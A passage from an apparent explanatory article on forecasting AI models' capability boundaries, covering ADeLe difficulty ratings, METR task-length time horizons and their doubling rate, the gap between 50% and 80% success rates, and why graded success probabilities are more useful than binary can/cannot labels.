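its chance is 1 / (1 + e^0.8), or about 31%. (The abilities and the curve are invented for illustration.)

Most models would probably pass, because the story is widely repeated online. This is partly why there is a scale for how unusual a question is. A familiar question rates low on it, so the predictor can allow for a memorised answer. The scale for the amount of work is needed because a longer task gives a model more chances to make a mistake, even if it requires no more skill. Ten easy additions in one question require no more mathematical skill than one, but a model that gets each right 95% of the time will get all ten right only about 60% of the time.

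Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues tested 15 models and found that ADeLe's ratings predicted success on individual questions better than two methods that work directly from a question's text, with the largest advantage on new tasks and benchmarks. A model's ratings for knowledge depended mostly on its size, while training it to reason at length raised its ratings for logic and mathematics. This fits the evidence that facts and skills behave differently, so a single measure of ability would predict poorly across both.

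ADeLe can make predictions about a task that no model has attempted, which the BIG-bench predictor can't. But its ratings describe what a question requires, and some failures have other causes. A model might write 600 words correctly and fail at 610, even though the longer task isn't noticeably more demanding. The ratings also don't show whether a model has learned a particular fact. Questions about the capitals of Toledo District and a neighbouring district could have identical ratings, even if the model knows only one of the answers.

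### Drawing the line by task length

The evaluation nonprofit METR measures long tasks, such as software projects, by the time a skilled person would need to complete them. According to *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, researchers time experts on a range of tasks, estimate how a model's success rate changes with task length, and find the length at which that rate falls to a chosen level, usually 50%. That length is the model's time horizon, which measures how long the work takes a person, not how long the model runs.

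In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months on METR's tasks, most of which involve software. The best models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. A "cannot do" label therefore goes out of date quickly. If this pace continued, the horizon would grow to eight times its current length in about 11 months.

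But a 50% success rate is much too low for most work that nobody checks. METR's estimates for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 were 14 hours 30 minutes at 50% success and 1 hour 3 minutes at 80%. Suppose that both points lie on a curve of the form

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where t is the length of the task and h is the 50% horizon. The two estimates then give a β of about 0.53, and success would reach 95% only for tasks of about three minutes. That figure is an extrapolation and may be too pessimistic, because a few faulty short tasks would flatten the whole curve. Even so, the gap between 50% and 80% shows that a long horizon doesn't make a model reliable on tasks well inside it.

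A model with a 50% horizon could also have an even chance on every task of that length, or it could always succeed on half of them and never on the others. Retrying a failed task would often help in the first case but would be useless in the second. A developer has to run the same task repeatedly to tell the difference.

Tasks can be hard for reasons other than length. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models did worse on work requiring judgement. Models designed new AI tests for METR's staff, who considered none of them useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A time horizon measured on software tasks with clear answers shouldn't be applied to work like this.

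*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues that results on test tasks also differ greatly from those in everyday work. It compares 80% horizons, the length of task a model can complete 80% of the time. Those estimated from METR's results and a general ability index were 33 times those reported inside OpenAI and 41 times those reported inside Google. The companies' figures come from real projects and METR's from test tasks, so both may be right. But a horizon measured on one set of tasks may be a poor guide to the horizon on another.

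### Graded boundaries and two-way labels

Labelling tasks only as "can" or "cannot" would treat very different tasks alike. According to its curve, Claude Opus 4.6 should succeed at 86% of half-hour tasks, 52% of 12-hour tasks and 48% of 17-hour tasks. A 50% cut-off puts the half-hour and 12-hour tasks inside the knowledge boundary and the 17-hour tasks outside it, although the 12-hour and 17-hour tasks are almost equally risky. Keeping the percentages lets each user choose a cut-off, such as 50% for code that will be tested automatically and 95% for work that nobody will review.

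The percentages are only as reliable as the scale they are based on. They work best when difficulty rises steadily and the new task resembles the old ones. A developer moving from software to legal research would do better to test a small sample of legal tasks than to rely on a precise forecast based on software tasks.

Graded forecasts work less well for individual facts. The WikiProfile results showed that models recall facts about better-known subjects more often, which helps a developer decide which kinds of question need a search tool. But finding out whether a model knows the capital of Toledo District still requires asking it that question under several prompts. SliCK's four labels are then more useful than a known/unknown split, because they separate the facts the model always recalls from those that depend on the prompt.
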